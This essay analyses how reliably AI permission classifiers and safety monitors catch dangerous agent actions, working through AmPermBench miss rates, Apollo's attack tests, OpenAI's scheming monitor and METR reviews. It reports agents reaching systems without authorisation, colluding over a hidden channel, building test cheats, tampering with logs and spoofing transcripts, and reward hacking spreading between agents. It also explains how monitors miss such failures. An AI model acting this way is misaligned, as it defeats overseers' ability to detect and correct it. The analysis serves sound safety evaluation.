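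The study is good evidence that auto mode stops many more of the blatantly dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But the testers worked in a test environment, and developers whose own databases were at risk might pay more attention.

Tests that use clearly dangerous commands provide weaker evidence about the dangerous actions that agents take unprompted. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared history. Clearly dangerous commands don't test this judgement about consent very well.

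### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement directly with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts that ask an agent to do routine maintenance where authorised and unauthorised targets lie close together. A user might ask the agent to cancel an old computing job for a particular ticket when the system also holds other people's jobs. Each of the four kinds of task has 32 prompts, which differ in how explicit the request is, how many targets it could match and how much damage a mistake would do.

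The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 20%. The last column of the table leaves out the file edits that never reached the classifier.

| Task | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Miss rate | Miss rate of the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% | 50% |
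| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% | 83% |
| Deleting code branches | 22 | 17 | 77% | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% | 70% |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because auto mode doesn't check every action. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 (36%) were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without a check. Nearly all of these came from the stored-files task. The benchmark kept its list of stored files in the project folder, and the agent edited the list directly when it couldn't find the usual deletion command. Even if the classifier had missed only 17% of the other actions, auto mode would have missed 47% of the total (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.17).

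Editing a local list wouldn't usually delete anything from real cloud storage, so this may happen less often in practice than in the benchmark. But Ji and colleagues point out that some projects control live systems through local files. In those projects, an edit may take effect before the user can review it.

The rest of the difference comes from the mix of cases. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of blatant violations and 70% of borderline ones. Its miss rate would be 17% on a test with 12% borderline cases and 70% on a test with only borderline cases. Ji and colleagues accept that their figure and Anthropic's are not comparable, but they describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic when it comes from 52 selected actions. Neither test shows the miss rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows what share of real violations are borderline.

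The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks in AmPermBench. Deleting stored files accounts for 59% of the unauthorised actions, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. Ji and colleagues' 95% interval, from 74% to 87%, comes from a cluster bootstrap over prompts, so it shows how the result might vary with new wordings of the same four tasks. To estimate how it might vary with new kinds of task, each task has to be treated as a cluster, and there are only four. The average of the four tasks' miss rates is 75%, with an interval from about 49% to 100%.

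Another language model, Claude Opus, assigned the labels, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But if the same share of all 253 labels is disputable, about 30 could be wrong. In the worst case, if all 30 are harmless actions counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

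The benchmark results also suggest that the classifier's decisions depend partly on how broad an action looks. Its miss rate was 94% when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broadest. The intervals for these two rates overlap (83% to 100% and 66% to 89%), although Ji and colleagues write that they don't. The pattern is also weaker within individual tasks.

### Later tests and flagged sessions

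These results apply to the classifier as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

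The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a real improvement. Even that result covers only attacks Apollo thought of, just as the clean result in the Trajectory Labs test covers only that firm's scenarios.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At level 7, an agent might delete rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

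Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. But the number of harmful sessions also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag. If they flagged 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 3,000 of a million auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would be the more dangerous of the two whenever its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't report the flag rates.

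Users also choose their mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a reviewer who opens a flagged session is less likely to find serious unrequested harm if the session ran in auto mode. It can't measure harm in sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

OpenAI's figures from March 2026 show about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of its coding agents' trajectories. These figures cover far more activity but include no miss rate. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation reached the highest alert level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues hidden goals of its own.

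If there were 30 million trajectories, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below about one in 10 million. The rate of scheming could be higher, because the monitor may miss some cases. If it recognised only 1% of scheming agents, the upper limit on scheming would be about one in 100,000. OpenAI would need confirmed examples of scheming to measure the monitor's recall, and researchers have hardly any.

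OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not. IT Brief UK does not give the number of employee reports. If there were 10, a monitor with a recall of 74% would still have a 5% chance of flagging them all. If there were 50, a monitor with a recall of 94% would have the same chance.

Even these limits assume that employees report a random sample of failures, rather than mainly the obvious ones. Suppose there are 200 failures, 50 obvious and 150 subtle. Employees report 20 obvious ones and no subtle ones, while the monitor catches all 50 obvious ones and 30 subtle ones. The monitor has flagged every reported failure, but its recall is only 80 out of 200, or 40%. The auto-mode study found the same tendency on a smaller scale, since the classifier missed fewer of the commands that people had refused.

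The overlap does show that the monitor finds things employees overlook, and a single unflagged report would have revealed a weakness.

### Whether a search would find more

A monitor can also miss failures because nobody runs it on the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

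Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it noticed that it had missed another set of transcripts involving internet access. That set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

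Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, even if the incidents are independent. These four were not independent, because they all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The wider search is therefore strong evidence that there is no longer a large gap in the records Anthropic searches, but weak evidence that Claude would recognise a different kind of incident.

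METR raised a similar question about Anthropic's safety case as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had been shown to work.

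Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so it assesses the argument but does not include a new test of the monitors.

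Their doubt matters because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. If Anthropic's methods gave a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk was low and 80% when it was high, such a result would reduce a 10% probability of high risk to only 8.6%.

### Failures that spread between agents

The incident that METR investigated at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how closely connected AI failures can be. OpenAI was testing agents on the ExploitGym security tasks, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in isolated sandboxes used an unauthorised communication channel. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days looking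 for ways to make the scoring system accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A monitor that relies on an agent's transcript could miss a failure because the transcript is false.

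Counting the 700 agents as 700 independent failures would make the estimate of recall look far too precise. If a detector flagged 630 of them, the confidence interval would run from 88% to 92%. If the detector's results for different agents had a correlation of only 0.1, the 700 would count as about ten independent failures, and the interval would run from 60% to 98%. Even this wider interval is based on a single incident, and the detector might do much better or worse on the next one.

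Clustering also affects how often failures seem to occur. Suppose one agent in 10,000 takes part in an attack on average, but every attack involves 700 agents. A log of a million agents would contain 100 attackers on average, yet about 87% of such logs would contain none. An operator who assumed that agents act independently would conclude from an empty log that attacks were far rarer than they are.

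Experiments show that one agent's failure can cause failures in other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so they could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions prohibited cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents in teams could see that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

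Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and showed each agent the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On another problem, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions, so failures depended on the task as well as the neighbours.

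Catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread this way in ordinary use.

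These experiments measure how misbehaviour clusters, but the uncertainty of a recall estimate depends on how a detector's misses cluster, which can differ. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a detector could catch some cheats and miss others. Agents that share a method, as in the ExploitGym incident, are more likely to be caught or missed together.

This also determines whether a large incident is easy to notice. If a detector has a 1% chance of catching each of 700 agents, independently of the others, it will almost certainly catch at least one, but if all 700 use a method it can't detect, it may catch none. An operator who wants to know about attacks therefore needs to measure both the share of dangerous actions flagged and the share of incidents that raise at least one alert.
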